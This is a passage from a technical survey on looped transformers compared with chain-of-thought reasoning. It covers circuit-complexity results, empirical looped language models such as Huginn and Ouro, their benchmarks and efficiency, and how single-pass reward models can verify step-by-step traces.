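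2. Such conversions turn every problem in NL into reachability, which a padded transformer can solve with about log n rounds. The same number of rounds is therefore enough for everything in NL, including any conversion that a machine with O(log n) memory can compute.
3. A machine of that kind can convert any problem in TCᵈ into circuit evaluation, by copying the input and writing out the circuit for that input length. The transformer then evaluates the circuit.

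During evaluation, each gate has a token that holds 0, 1 or "undefined". In the first layer of each round, every wire copies the current value of the gate it comes from. In the second, every gate averages the values on its incoming wires. If any of them is undefined, the gate stays undefined. Otherwise, the share of ones determines the gate's value. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are.

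Suppose the circuit takes the majority of x₁, x₂ ∨ x₃ and ¬x₃, and the input is 010. After the inputs get their values, the next round sets the OR and NOT gates to 1 but leaves the majority gate undefined, because two of its three wires had no value when the round began. One round later, those wires carry 0, 1 and 1, so the majority gate's value becomes 1. The number of rounds depends on the circuit's depth, regardless of how many gates it has.

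The circuit might be deeper than the number of rounds allows. For example, its depth might be 5·log n when the model runs log N rounds on a text of length N. The conversion therefore adds dummy gates until the circuit's description has at least n⁵ symbols, which makes log N at least 5·log n.

Padded transformers with polylogarithmically many rounds therefore compute exactly the problems in NC. Svete and colleagues showed that with constant precision, the same number of rounds gives ACᵈ (the class with the same depth but no majority gates) instead of TCᵈ. For d ≥ 1, nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and since TCᵈ lies within ACᵈ⁺¹, constant precision increases the number of rounds needed by at most a factor of log n. Constant-precision models rely on positional encodings to supply quotients and remainders that they can't compute.

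### Why the two papers name different circuit families

The 2025 result for looped models covers L-uniform circuits, which a machine with O(log n) memory can build. The 2026 result covers FO-uniform circuits, whose wiring a first-order formula can describe. This requirement is stricter, but it gives the same class TCᵈ for d ≥ 1, because a circuit of depth log n can carry out any computation that needs only O(log n) memory. An FO-uniform circuit can therefore compute the wiring of an L-uniform one and then evaluate it, with only a constant-factor increase in depth. Merrill and Sabharwal didn't see how to describe the repeated layers by a first-order formula, so they proved the 2025 result for the looser condition.

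This argument fails at constant depth, because nobody knows whether TC⁰ circuits can compute everything that O(log n) memory allows. The two papers also study different models at that depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer uses one set of weights for all input lengths and reaches FO-uniform TC⁰. Svete and colleagues' transformers can use different weights for each length and reach L-uniform TC⁰, which might be a larger class.

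### The same number of rounds and written steps

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written steps with computation that stays in a model's hidden vectors. Its results cover looped transformers and Coconut, which feeds its last hidden vector, instead of a token, back in as the next input.

In a computation graph, each node combines earlier results. Each written step handles one node, as in the gate-by-gate simulation of circuits. A looped model can handle all the nodes at one level together, so it needs as many rounds as the graph has levels. For example, multiplying 64 permutations in a tree takes 63 products arranged in six levels, so it needs 63 written steps but only six rounds of looping.

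With (log n)ᵏ rounds, looped models can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, whereas (log n)ᵏ written steps stay within TCᵏ⁻¹. If TCᵏ⁻¹ ≠ TCᵏ, loops are therefore strictly more powerful than the same number of written steps. The bound on written steps extends the earlier argument that a circuit can try all chains of logarithmic length at once. For an input of length one million, a chain of 400 tokens splits into 20 pieces of 20 tokens, and a constant-depth circuit can replace each piece. In general, a chain of (log n)² tokens becomes a circuit of depth about log n. The bound doesn't rule out solving the A₅ task with (log n)² tokens, because that task is in TC¹.

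Xu and Sato allow a different model for each input length, and vectors large enough to hold results from the whole circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal use padding instead of large vectors, and one set of weights for all input lengths, so the power of loops doesn't depend on either allowance.

Comparing the number of rounds with the number of tokens favours loops, because each round updates every position. Six rounds over 64 positions make 384 updates, while a chain of 64 tokens makes 64. Xu and Sato argue that a round and a token take similar time, because generating one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle while it waits for memory. Their argument is less convincing when each round must also update n³ padding tokens.

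They also trained both kinds of model on four tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 rounds | 6 rounds | 8 rounds | 16 written steps | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 64 group elements | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
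| Edit distance between strings | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Looped models solved the group task with six rounds, the number a tree over 64 elements would require. Loops had their largest advantage on arithmetic, but on edit distance and connectivity the longest chains scored slightly higher than eight rounds of looping. The shorter chains may also have been harder to learn, since the models had to skip steps of the algorithm they trained on. The experiment supports the claim that loops need fewer steps, but it doesn't test the asymptotic separation.

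### Polynomially many rounds

Polynomially many written steps are enough for P-complete problems, which polylogarithmically many loops can't solve unless NC = P.

This advantage disappears if the model may also loop polynomially many times. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, proved that a looped model can simulate T written steps with T rounds. They observe that chain of thought is a kind of loop that produces one token per round. The looped model needs scratch positions in its input to hold the simulated chain, and padding tokens can provide them. With polynomially many rounds and padding tokens, it can therefore solve every problem in P. It can't go beyond P, because a Turing machine can carry out all the rounds in polynomial time.

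At that point looping no longer saves sequential steps in general. It may even use more arithmetic, since each pass of a simple loop recomputes every position, while a written step computes only one new token.

### Sampled chains and approximate counting

The comparison so far assumes that the model always picks its highest-scoring token. If the model samples instead, a chain of thought can use the sampled tokens as random bits, but in Xu and Sato's looped models the rounds are deterministic and only the output tokens are random.

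Random bits are useful for counting. A formula can list several alternatives, each requiring some variables to be true and others to be false. Counting the assignments that satisfy at least one alternative is hard because the alternatives can overlap. Trying random assignments isn't enough, because if the only alternative fixes 30 variables, a random assignment satisfies it about once in a billion tries.

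Karp, Luby and Madras published a method in 1989 that avoids this problem. On each try, it picks an alternative with probability proportional to the number of assignments that satisfy it, and fills in the remaining variables at random. It then checks whether the chosen alternative is the first one that the assignment satisfies, so that each assignment counts only once. With m alternatives, the check succeeds with probability at least 1/m. The success rate gives an estimate that is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. The running time is polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Nobody knows a deterministic method with a comparable guarantee.

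Xu and Sato assume that some self-reducible counting problems have an efficient randomised approximation but no efficient deterministic one. In a self-reducible problem, fixing the first part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Under this assumption, sampled chains of thought of polynomial length can approximate some counts that polynomially many deterministic loops can't.

The result extends to generating solutions at random. The formula "x₁ or x₂" has three solutions, 01, 10 and 11. To choose each with equal probability, a model must output 1 first with probability 2/3, because two of the three solutions start with 1. Each probability is a ratio of two counts, so a model that can't approximate the counts can't always approximate the probabilities.

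Xu and Sato's assumption is less secure than TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because many complexity theorists expect that deterministic algorithms can replace randomised ones with at most a polynomial slowdown. If this also holds for problems that only need a correct answer when the count is clearly above or below a threshold, a deterministic algorithm could approximate the count by binary search, and the assumption would be false. Sampled chains could still use simple randomised methods for which nobody has yet found a deterministic substitute.

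In the graph colouring experiments, answers from sampled chains of thought were spread more evenly over the valid colourings, while the looped model's answers were concentrated on a smaller set. This agrees with the theorem, but it describes how trained models behaved, not what looped models could do with ideal weights.

### What a loop can remember

The loops described so far keep a vector at every position. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) studies loops that carry only a few vectors, called slots, from one round to the next. These loops can reread the input in each round but can't store intermediate results at the input positions.

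Such a loop carries s·d·p bits if it has s slots of d entries each and stores each entry in p bits. With 16 slots of 512 entries at 16 bits per entry, that is about 131,000 bits. A loop that keeps a vector of the same size for each of 8,000 input tokens carries about 66 million bits. A chain of 8,000 written tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 stores about 125,000 bits, roughly as much as the 16 slots, but the chain can keep growing.

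A Turing machine can simulate the compressed loop with little memory. For each attention operation it reads through the input three times: first to find the highest score, then to add up the exponentials, and finally to form the weighted average. It keeps no separate result for each input token, and it can reuse the same memory in every round. T rounds therefore need only

O(s·d·p + log n + log T)

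bits. If the state is polylogarithmic, even n^(log n) rounds fit into polylogarithmic memory. Under the standard assumption that some problems in P need more memory than that, these loops can't solve any P-complete problem, while polynomially long chains of thought can. The result doesn't apply to loops that keep a vector at every position, so it doesn't conflict with the simulation by Saunshi and colleagues.

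Zhang also trained small models to follow k separate chains of pointers among 16 cells, with 16 rounds and ten training runs per setting. When there were fewer slots than chains, mean accuracy was about 4 per cent. A loop with a vector for every cell reached 99.9 per cent for two, four and eight chains. But a pointer to one of 16 cells takes four bits, so a single slot could hold more than one. The failures therefore came from how the models learned to use their slots, not from the memory limit in the theorem. Training was unreliable even with plenty of slots. Runs with 16 slots and eight chains ranged from near failure to near-perfect accuracy.

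### Exchanging written tokens for loops

Loops can also replace part of a chain of thought. In October 2026, Zhou and Lu constructed transformers that run L rounds for every token they write. This divides both the number of written tokens and the context window by L, compared with the same simulation without loops.

The construction starts from Li and Wang's queue simulation, in which each written token records one step of the queue machine. With L rounds per token, the model runs L steps internally and writes only the state after the last step. The cache keeps the intermediate results in separate entries for each round. For example, round 2 at one position reads what round 2 stored at an earlier position.

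For a queue of seven symbols and L = 3, a window of three positions is enough. The first passes are as follows.

| Position | Machine steps in this pass | Steps that produced the symbols it reads | Next state it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 1, 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 9, 10, 11 | 3, 4, 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 12, 13, 14 | 6, 7, 8 | 15 |

Position 1 stores the symbols from steps 3, 4 and 5, one in each round's cache. At position 3, the three rounds retrieve these symbols in order, each from two positions back.

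Looping in this way doesn't reduce the total computation or the total cache. For a Turing machine with a million tape cells, one version of the simulation needs about 1,000 tokens per machine step. Ignoring constant factors, using L = 1,000 loops reduces this to one token per step and shrinks the window from a million positions to 1,000. The model still runs its block about 1,000 times per machine step and still stores about a million cache entries. Unlike the loops that reach TCᵏ, these loops run the original steps one after another, so they don't make the computation more parallel.

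The construction also assumes a preloaded cache. In the small example, the cache must already hold the entries for steps 0 to 5, across three rounds at two positions, before the model writes anything. Zhou and Lu don't show that reading a prompt in the normal way would produce these entries, and their bounds leave out the work of loading them. This omission could matter most for short computations, where loading might be a large share of the total work.

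Their result implies that the length of a visible chain may not show how much sequential computation a model has done. Zhou and Lu suggest that such a model could be hard to train at large L because ordinary next-token training gives no direct feedback on the hidden steps.

The table below assumes precision of order log n and, for padded loops, polynomially many padding tokens.

| Method | Resource | Class reached | Do the steps run in parallel? |
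|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, constant depth | Polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC⁰ | Yes |
| Polynomial width, constant depth | Longer vectors | Within TC⁰ | Yes |
| Padded loops | (log n)ᵈ rounds, d ≥ 1 | Exactly TCᵈ; NC over all d | Within a round, yes; the rounds run in sequence |
| Padded loops | Polynomially many rounds | Exactly P | Within a round, yes; the rounds run in sequence |
| Compressed loops | Polylogarithmic state, up to n^(log n) rounds | Within polylogarithmic space | Within a round, yes; the rounds run in sequence |
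| Written steps | (log n)ᵏ tokens, k ≥ 1 | Within TCᵏ⁻¹ | No |
| Written steps | Polynomially many tokens | Exactly P | No |
| Written steps with L loops per token | L times fewer tokens and a window L times smaller | The same simulated computation as without loops | No |

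## Looped language models in practice

In the theorems about looping, the number of loops can grow with the input length. Developers of looped language models usually fix the number in advance, often between 2 and 32, and use it for inputs of every length. With a fixed number of loops, the model is a deeper constant-depth transformer with repeated weights, so each next-token prediction is still within TC⁰. Extra loops can still help at ordinary input lengths if the model learns to do serial work in them. In most experiments so far, a few loops improve multi-step reasoning, but the gains then flatten or reverse, sometimes after the second loop.

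### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters and three parts. The opening layers P (the prelude) turn the input x into vectors e. The core R, the only part that repeats, updates a state s. The closing layers C (the coda) turn the last state into next-token probabilities p:

e = P(x), s₀ = random noise,

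sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r,

p = C(sᵣ).

The core receives e again in every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which repeats one simple update but needs the data each time. The random start makes the state more likely to settle in the same place wherever it begins. Huginn stores only eight layers, two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda, but 32 loops give it a depth of 2 + 4·32 + 2 = 132.

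During training, the number of loops varied at random around a mean of 32. Most draws fell below the mean and a few were much larger, so the model had to work at many depths. Gradients flowed back through only the last eight loops, which kept memory use constant. The training data contained about 800 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics.

The first two attempts failed. In the first, the state became identical for every token. For the second, Geiping and colleagues rescaled the token embeddings, rearranged the normalisation layers and let the model learn how to combine the state with e. This model recovered from the collapse but learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt succeeded after they restored the original arrangement of the normalisation layers and lowered the learning rate.

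The final model's scores, in per cent, rose with the number of loops on four multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Loops | ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | HellaSwag (plausible endings) | MMLU (exam questions) | SciQ (science facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 23.3 | 84.8 |
| 8 | 32.5 | 45.1 | 24.9 | 91.5 |
| 16 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 29.2 | 93.6 |
| 32 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 93.5 |

The SciQ score stopped improving at 16 loops, while scores on the other three benchmarks were still rising at 32. Geiping and colleagues also report that the HellaSwag score nearly peaks at just eight loops, which is inconsistent with its 20-point gain here between 8 and 32 loops.

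On ARC-Challenge, the useful number of loops grew with the amount of text the model had to consider. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, after about 20 with one example, and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. This resembles the theory, in which longer inputs need more rounds, although 32 was also the mean number of loops in training.

Huginn can stop looping early without extra training. After each loop, the software compares the new next-token distribution with the previous one and stops when the KL divergence, a measure of how much they differ, falls below 0.0005. This lowered the score on a conversation benchmark only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56. The stopping point is a poor measure of how much serial work a question needs, since questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics questions.

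### Ouro

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn. Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter model has 48, so four loops give depths of 96 and 192 layers.

Training began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. Zhu and colleagues suspect that passing gradients through many loops amplifies small disturbances. They cut the number of loops to four after three trillion tokens and kept it there.

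Ouro also learns when to stop. After loop t, a small gate gives the probability λₜ of stopping there, if the model hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at loop t is

p(t) = λₜ · (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)···(1 − λₜ₋₁),

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the first three loops, the four stopping probabilities are 0.1, 0.27, 0.315 and 0.315. The model stops once their running total reaches a chosen threshold. The totals here are 0.1, 0.37, 0.685 and 1, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after the third loop and one of 0.3 after the second.

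Training this gate only to reduce prediction error would push it to always use every loop. Later loops predict slightly better at first, so they receive more weight and more training, which improves them further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues add a term to the training loss that rewards spreading the probability over several loops. In a second stage, they freeze the language model and train only the gate, with labels that favour another loop when it would reduce a token's loss by more than 0.005.

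### Gains on reasoning and on recall

With four loops, Ouro's scores compare with those of larger unlooped Qwen3 models as follows, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
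| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Ouro trails on MMLU, which depends heavily on factual knowledge, and has its largest lead in mathematics. But the models were trained on different data, and Ouro's later training stages contained a lot of mathematics and worked solutions, so looping may explain only part of the lead. After fine-tuning on reasoning, the 2.6B Ouro model solved 50.3 per cent of the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, on its first try. Qwen3 4B solved 51.3 per cent and Qwen3 8B solved 66.7 per cent.

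In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and unlooped models both store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models are much better at combining facts. To name the birthplace of an author's mother, for example, a model must first identify the mother and then look up where she was born. An unlooped model can use the second fact only if a later layer stores it, while a looped model can look it up in the same layers on the next loop.

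*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of silent multi-step lookup on models trained from scratch. Looped models could combine known facts in new ways and follow longer chains of facts than those in training, while unlooped transformers struggled with both.

Evidence from general benchmarks is less consistent. Geiping and colleagues trained a twin of Huginn that ran the core only once, and compared the two after 180 billion tokens. On GSM8K with written reasoning, the looped model scored 9.0 per cent and the twin 1.8. They say the advantage is especially large on harder tasks such as ARC-Challenge and smaller on SciQ, which mainly tests recall. But the gain was 2.2 points on ARC-Challenge and 7.4 on SciQ, so the claim holds for GSM8K but not for these two benchmarks.

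In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) converted OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, into a looped model and continued training it. They trained an unlooped control on the same 50 billion tokens. With four loops, the looped model scored higher than the control by a relative 26.5 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, 6.3 per cent on 17 other tasks, and 9.0 per cent on the two knowledge tasks among those 17.

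The order was different in very small models. In *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 100 million parameters. Four loops of the full stack raised the average score from 8.8 to 11.2 on knowledge and common sense, but only from 11.2 to 11.7 on symbolic reasoning. Scores on one common-sense task ranged from −31 to −2 across three variants (zero marks the baseline), so these averages are noisy and give only weak evidence.

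Looping's gains on word problems and on questions that require chaining facts are well supported. Looping doesn't seem to increase how much a model can store, but it can raise scores on knowledge tests somewhat.

### Equal parameters, depth or compute

Most of these comparisons give the looped model more computation than the non-looped one. Huginn at 32 loops runs each token through 132 layers, while a non-looped model with the same number of parameters runs it through eight.

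Another possible baseline is an unlooped model of the same depth, which has more parameters. According to Zhu and colleagues, Saunshi and colleagues' experiments with trained models show that looped transformers can match much deeper unlooped ones on reasoning tasks. Repeated layers can therefore replace many distinct ones on such tasks, which saves parameters. However, running a layer twice takes about as much arithmetic as running two different layers.

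Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue that the fair baseline is an unlooped model with the same training compute. By their rule, Ouro 2.6B with four loops should be compared with a 10.4-billion-parameter model, and Huginn with a 112-billion-parameter one. The Huginn figure is too high, because only its core of about 1.5 billion parameters repeats. Counting the core 32 times and everything else once gives about 50 billion. Geiping and colleagues also estimate that running Huginn takes about as much compute as running a 50-billion-parameter model.

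Scaling studies have mostly found that looping does worse on this measure. According to Gao and colleagues, making a model N times larger usually works better than looping it N times with the same compute. They designed their Loopie models to overcome this disadvantage. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The larger version uses 2 billion of its 20 billion.

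To build their looped model, Gao and colleagues started from an unlooped model with 48 layers, halved the number of stored layers, and ran each layer twice. This reduced the memory needed for training, which allowed larger batches and faster steps. They used the time saved to train a somewhat bigger model, with 27 wider layers. They report that it substantially outperformed the unlooped model for the same training time.

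However, Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie does about 42 per cent more arithmetic in its layers than the other model, so the result shows that looping can be worthwhile on particular hardware. Loopie also matches the theory less closely than Huginn or Ouro does. It runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on, whereas the theoretical constructions for following a shuffle or searching a graph repeat a whole block of layers in every round.

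### How many loops keep helping

Running the same trained weights for more loops is one way to test whether extra loops help. Huginn's scores on most tasks rose as the number of loops increased to 32. A version with averaged weights scored 47.2 per cent on GSM8K at 64 loops, compared with 42.1 per cent for the original at 32, but the two runs differ in weights as well as loops.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) report in *Solve the Loop* that Ouro becomes less accurate when run for more than the four loops used in training. Zhu and colleagues found, however, that its harmful responses kept decreasing beyond four loops.

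Kohli and colleagues give the best evidence that extra loops can let a model perform extra serial steps. When run for more loops, their models followed longer chains of facts than any they had seen in training. Too many loops made the predictions worse, a failure the researchers call overthinking, and this limited how long a chain the models could follow.

A second kind of test trains a separate model for each number of loops. Chen and colleagues trained three, with random loop counts averaging 4, 8 and 32. Their GSM8K scores, in per cent, were:

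| Average loops in training | After one loop | After the average number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.9 | 56.2 |
| 8 | 22.6 | 56.3 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 57.0 |

Increasing the number of loops from 4 to 32 raised accuracy by less than one point. The 32-loop model needed many loops to match the accuracy that the 4-loop model reached in four, so it had mostly spread similar work over more steps. The unlooped control scored 44.1 per cent. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the extra loops helped more, raising accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent.

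In *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter coding models on 18 trillion tokens. The models made between one and four passes through their layers, and each was tested with the same number of passes as in training. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the one-pass model scored 43.0 per cent, the two-pass model 64.4 per cent and the three-pass model 27.6 per cent. The paper's subtitle recommends looping "only once", which means making two passes.

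This collapse may be specific to their parallel design. In each later loop, each token receives the preceding token's state from the previous loop instead of its own. This lets all the loops run at the same time, but it misaligns the states by one position. Yang and colleagues found that the misalignment does about the same harm in every loop, while the benefit of another loop shrinks quickly after the second. The design also reduces serial depth. The newest token passes through only one stack of layers before the model predicts the next token, so the loops add depth only to the processing of earlier tokens.

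### Looping only the tokens that need it

*Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether looping is a better use of compute than writing a longer chain of thought. The study added the Ouro and Huginn designs to Qwen3-1.7B after its pretraining, and gave an unlooped version the same further training. Each time compute was doubled through longer answers, the looped models gained about 2.1 to 2.3 points on AIME problems, compared with 1.8 for the unlooped one. But the looped models started lower, and the unlooped model was still more accurate over the range of compute that both covered.

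Many of the loops did little or nothing to improve predictions. In the Ouro version, the second loop left the prediction loss almost unchanged for 52 per cent of tokens and raised it for another 22 per cent.

TaH2, a method developed by You and colleagues, adds a small network that determines after each loop whether a token needs another. During training, tokens that have stopped go through one more loop to check whether stopping was right. The table gives average scores over ten benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science questions and tool use.

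| Design | Maximum loops | Average score (%) | Compute per token, relative to unlooped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlooped | 1 | 37.7 | 1.00 |
| Ouro | 2 | 37.3 | 1.91 |
| Ouro | 4 | 36.4 | 3.75 |
| Huginn | 3 | 38.2 | 1.90 |
| Huginn | 7 | 38.4 | 3.72 |
| TaH2 | 2 | 40.6 | 1.21 |
| TaH2 | 4 | 40.9 | 1.47 |
| TaH2 | 8 | 42.5 | 2.37 |

TaH2 kept improving as the loop limit rose to eight, the highest in the table. Each row is a separately trained model, so this doesn't show that a model can improve by running more loops than it did in training. The Ouro and Huginn results also involve loops added only after pretraining, which may be harder to learn than loops present from the start.

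### What changes from loop to loop

Chen and colleagues looked at the token their four-loop model would choose after each loop. At 95.6 per cent of positions, the top choice never changed. When the final choice differed from the first loop's, it was among the first loop's top five in 99.4 per cent of cases. The later loops therefore mostly reordered candidates that the first loop had already ranked highly.

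Small changes like these can still matter in a long answer. In a 200-token solution, a rate of 4.4 per cent means the top choice changes at some point in about nine positions, and each token affects everything the model writes afterwards. This may be how four loops raised accuracy on GSM8K by 15 points while leaving most individual predictions unchanged.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of step-by-step arithmetic in Huginn's intermediate states, though its methods couldn't rule it out. Huginn was also much less accurate on GSM8K questions when instructed to answer without writing out its reasoning. Looping may help Huginn write better reasoning steps, but it didn't replace them.

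Results from Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's Attractor Models suggest that some loops may be unnecessary after training. In these models, a normal transformer produces an initial output vector, and a smaller network refines it repeatedly until it almost stops changing. On hard Sudoku puzzles, a version with 27 million parameters reached 91.4 per cent accuracy after training on about 1,000 examples. But Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also found that the initial vector moves closer to the final result as training goes on, until a single fixed-depth pass is almost as accurate without the refinement.

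### Memory and latency

A standard implementation runs r loops one after another, so the model takes about r times as long to produce each token. It also stores keys and values (the data later tokens need for attention) for every layer in every loop, which multiplies the memory they take up by r. Huginn can overwrite old entries and keep only four loops' worth, and Geiping and colleagues saw no drop in its score on their conversation benchmark when it did so.

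Stopping early saves arithmetic but doesn't automatically save time, because servers process many requests together and tokens that stop after different numbers of loops no longer fit into a uniform batch. *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) describes a system that forms new batches between loops and can fill each free place with another token. If tokens need an average of 2.5 loops out of a maximum of four, generation can become at most 4/2.5 = 1.6 times as fast. The system achieved up to 99 per cent of the estimated maximum speed-up for Ouro and 83 to 96 per cent for Huginn, whose unrepeated layers make scheduling harder.

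Looping only part of each layer is another way to reduce computation. Lin and colleagues repeated the component that moves information between positions but ran the larger feedforward network once, which required 43 per cent less of the main matrix computation than looping both. On a small programmable chip, their 13-million-parameter model generated about 152 tokens per second with either one or four loops, because the extra loops ran while the chip was waiting for other weights to arrive. This benefit shrinks when memory is faster.

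### Training on a model's own deeper runs

Chen and colleagues use the word "preferences" in their subtitle, but the paper doesn't involve people or a reward model choosing between answers. A preference here is the next token that the model ranks highest. Their method has three steps:

1. A frozen copy of the looped model writes one answer to each question with four loops, always choosing its top-ranked token. No one checks the answers or removes wrong ones.
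2. The method trains the repeated block to produce the same text with a single loop. All other weights stay fixed.
3. The model uses the updated block in every loop.

Training on 50,000 mathematics questions raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 40.9 to 48.5 per cent with one loop and from 56.2 to 62.7 per cent with four. When the training answers came from single-loop runs instead of deeper ones, four-loop accuracy still rose to 59.3 per cent. So nearly half of the four-loop gain came from training the model on its own text, and the rest came from the deeper runs. The method barely helped Huginn at 32 loops, and it lowered Ouro's four-loop accuracy from 79.7 to 77.2 per cent.

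Reinforcement learning has also been difficult to combine with loops. Zhu and colleagues found that it didn't improve Ouro beyond supervised fine-tuning, partly because fast generation software is designed for every token to take the same path. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) extends the reward to the intermediate loops. With this training, Ouro 2.6B scored 26.7 per cent on the 2026 AIME (eight of 30 problems), while Qwen3 4B scored 3.3 per cent (one problem) after a standard form of reinforcement learning. Ouro used more computation for each token.

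### Looped models as judges

A looped reward model could give a single score without writing any reasoning, yet take more serial steps than an ordinary scalar reward model. It would still have the limits of a constant-depth model unless the number of loops grew with the length of the solution.

None of the experiments described here uses a looped model as a reward model or verifier, so they don't show whether one would outperform a scalar model that makes one pass. In *Learning from Recurrence* the looped model produces its own training text, and in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* it receives the reward.

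The gains on GSM8K may not carry over to judging. On GSM8K, a few changed tokens can redirect a long written solution, but a scalar reward model outputs a single number, with no later tokens over which a small improvement could build up. A fair test would compare looped and unlooped judges at equal compute on solutions of increasing length, and record the score after every loop to see where extra loops stop helping.

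## When a single-pass reward model can check a solution

Some solutions are much easier to check than to find, so the TC⁰ limit on a fixed-depth reward model doesn't by itself determine what the model can grade. One pass can test all the steps of a solution at once if every intermediate result is included, but if the solution gives only an answer, the model may have to redo all the serial work behind it.

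### An answer without its working

Suppose a question lists n even permutations of five objects, x₁ to xₙ, and a proposed answer gives their product as c. Multiplying both sides by c⁻¹ shows that

x₁x₂⋯xₙ = c exactly when x₁x₂⋯xₙc⁻¹ is the identity.

Checking the answer therefore means testing whether the product of a list with one more element is the identity, as in Barrington's theorem. According to *The Power Word Problem in Graph Products* (2022), this test is NC¹-complete under AC⁰ reductions, so a fixed-depth reward model that sees only the list and c can't judge every such answer correctly unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

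A perfect checker could also compute the product by testing all 60 possible values of c in parallel and returning the one that passes. Checking therefore saves at most a factor of 60 in circuit size and a few levels of depth.

For example, suppose five objects start in the order ABCDE and undergo eight swaps, at places 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 2 and 3 again. The proposed answer is ADBCE, given without intermediate steps. Swapping places 2 and 3 and then places 3 and 4 turns ADBCE back into ABCDE, so the answer is right exactly when the eight swaps followed by these two restore the starting order.

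A single pass can do part of this by counting. Eight swaps always produce an even permutation, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders. But ADBCE and CABDE are both even, so the model has to combine the swaps to tell which is right. Seventeen layers with suitable weights are enough to combine eight swaps. The conjecture that a single pass fails applies to lists that grow without limit.

Some bare answers are easier to check. You can check a completed Sudoku grid without seeing the steps that produced it, because a circuit can test every row, column and box in parallel.

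### Checking every step at once

Let x be the question and z₁, …, z_T the written steps. Suppose a fixed rule f determines each correct step from the text before it. A checker can then compute

V(x, z) = AND over t = 1, …, T of [ f(x z₁⋯zₜ₋₁) = zₜ ],

where the bracket is 1 if the two sides agree and 0 otherwise.

If every test passes, z₁ is correct because it depends only on x, so z₂ is correct too, and so on to the end. The tests can run in parallel because the trace already contains the text each one needs. If f is in TC⁰, the T copies of its circuit have constant depth when run side by side. The comparisons and the final AND add only a few levels, and the size stays polynomial as long as T does. A constant-depth circuit can therefore check a trace that takes T rounds to produce.

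The table shows the eight swaps with their intermediate orders, and a second trace with an error in step 5.

| Step | Places swapped | Correct trace | Trace with one error | Erroneous trace: test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | ABCDE | ABCDE | pass |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BACDE | BACDE | pass |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCADE | BCADE | pass |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | BCAED | BCAED | pass |
| 4 | 1 and 4 | ECABD | ECABD | pass |
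| 5 | 3 and 5 | ECDBA | EDABC | fail |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | EBDCA | EBADC | pass |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | ABDCE | CBADE | pass |
| 8 | 2 and 3 | ADBCE | CABDE | pass |

In step 5, the second trace swaps places 2 and 5 instead of 3 and 5. Steps 6 to 8 are each correct given the row above, so they carry the error to the wrong final answer, CABDE. That answer is an even permutation, so counting swaps wouldn't expose the error, but the test on row 5 does.

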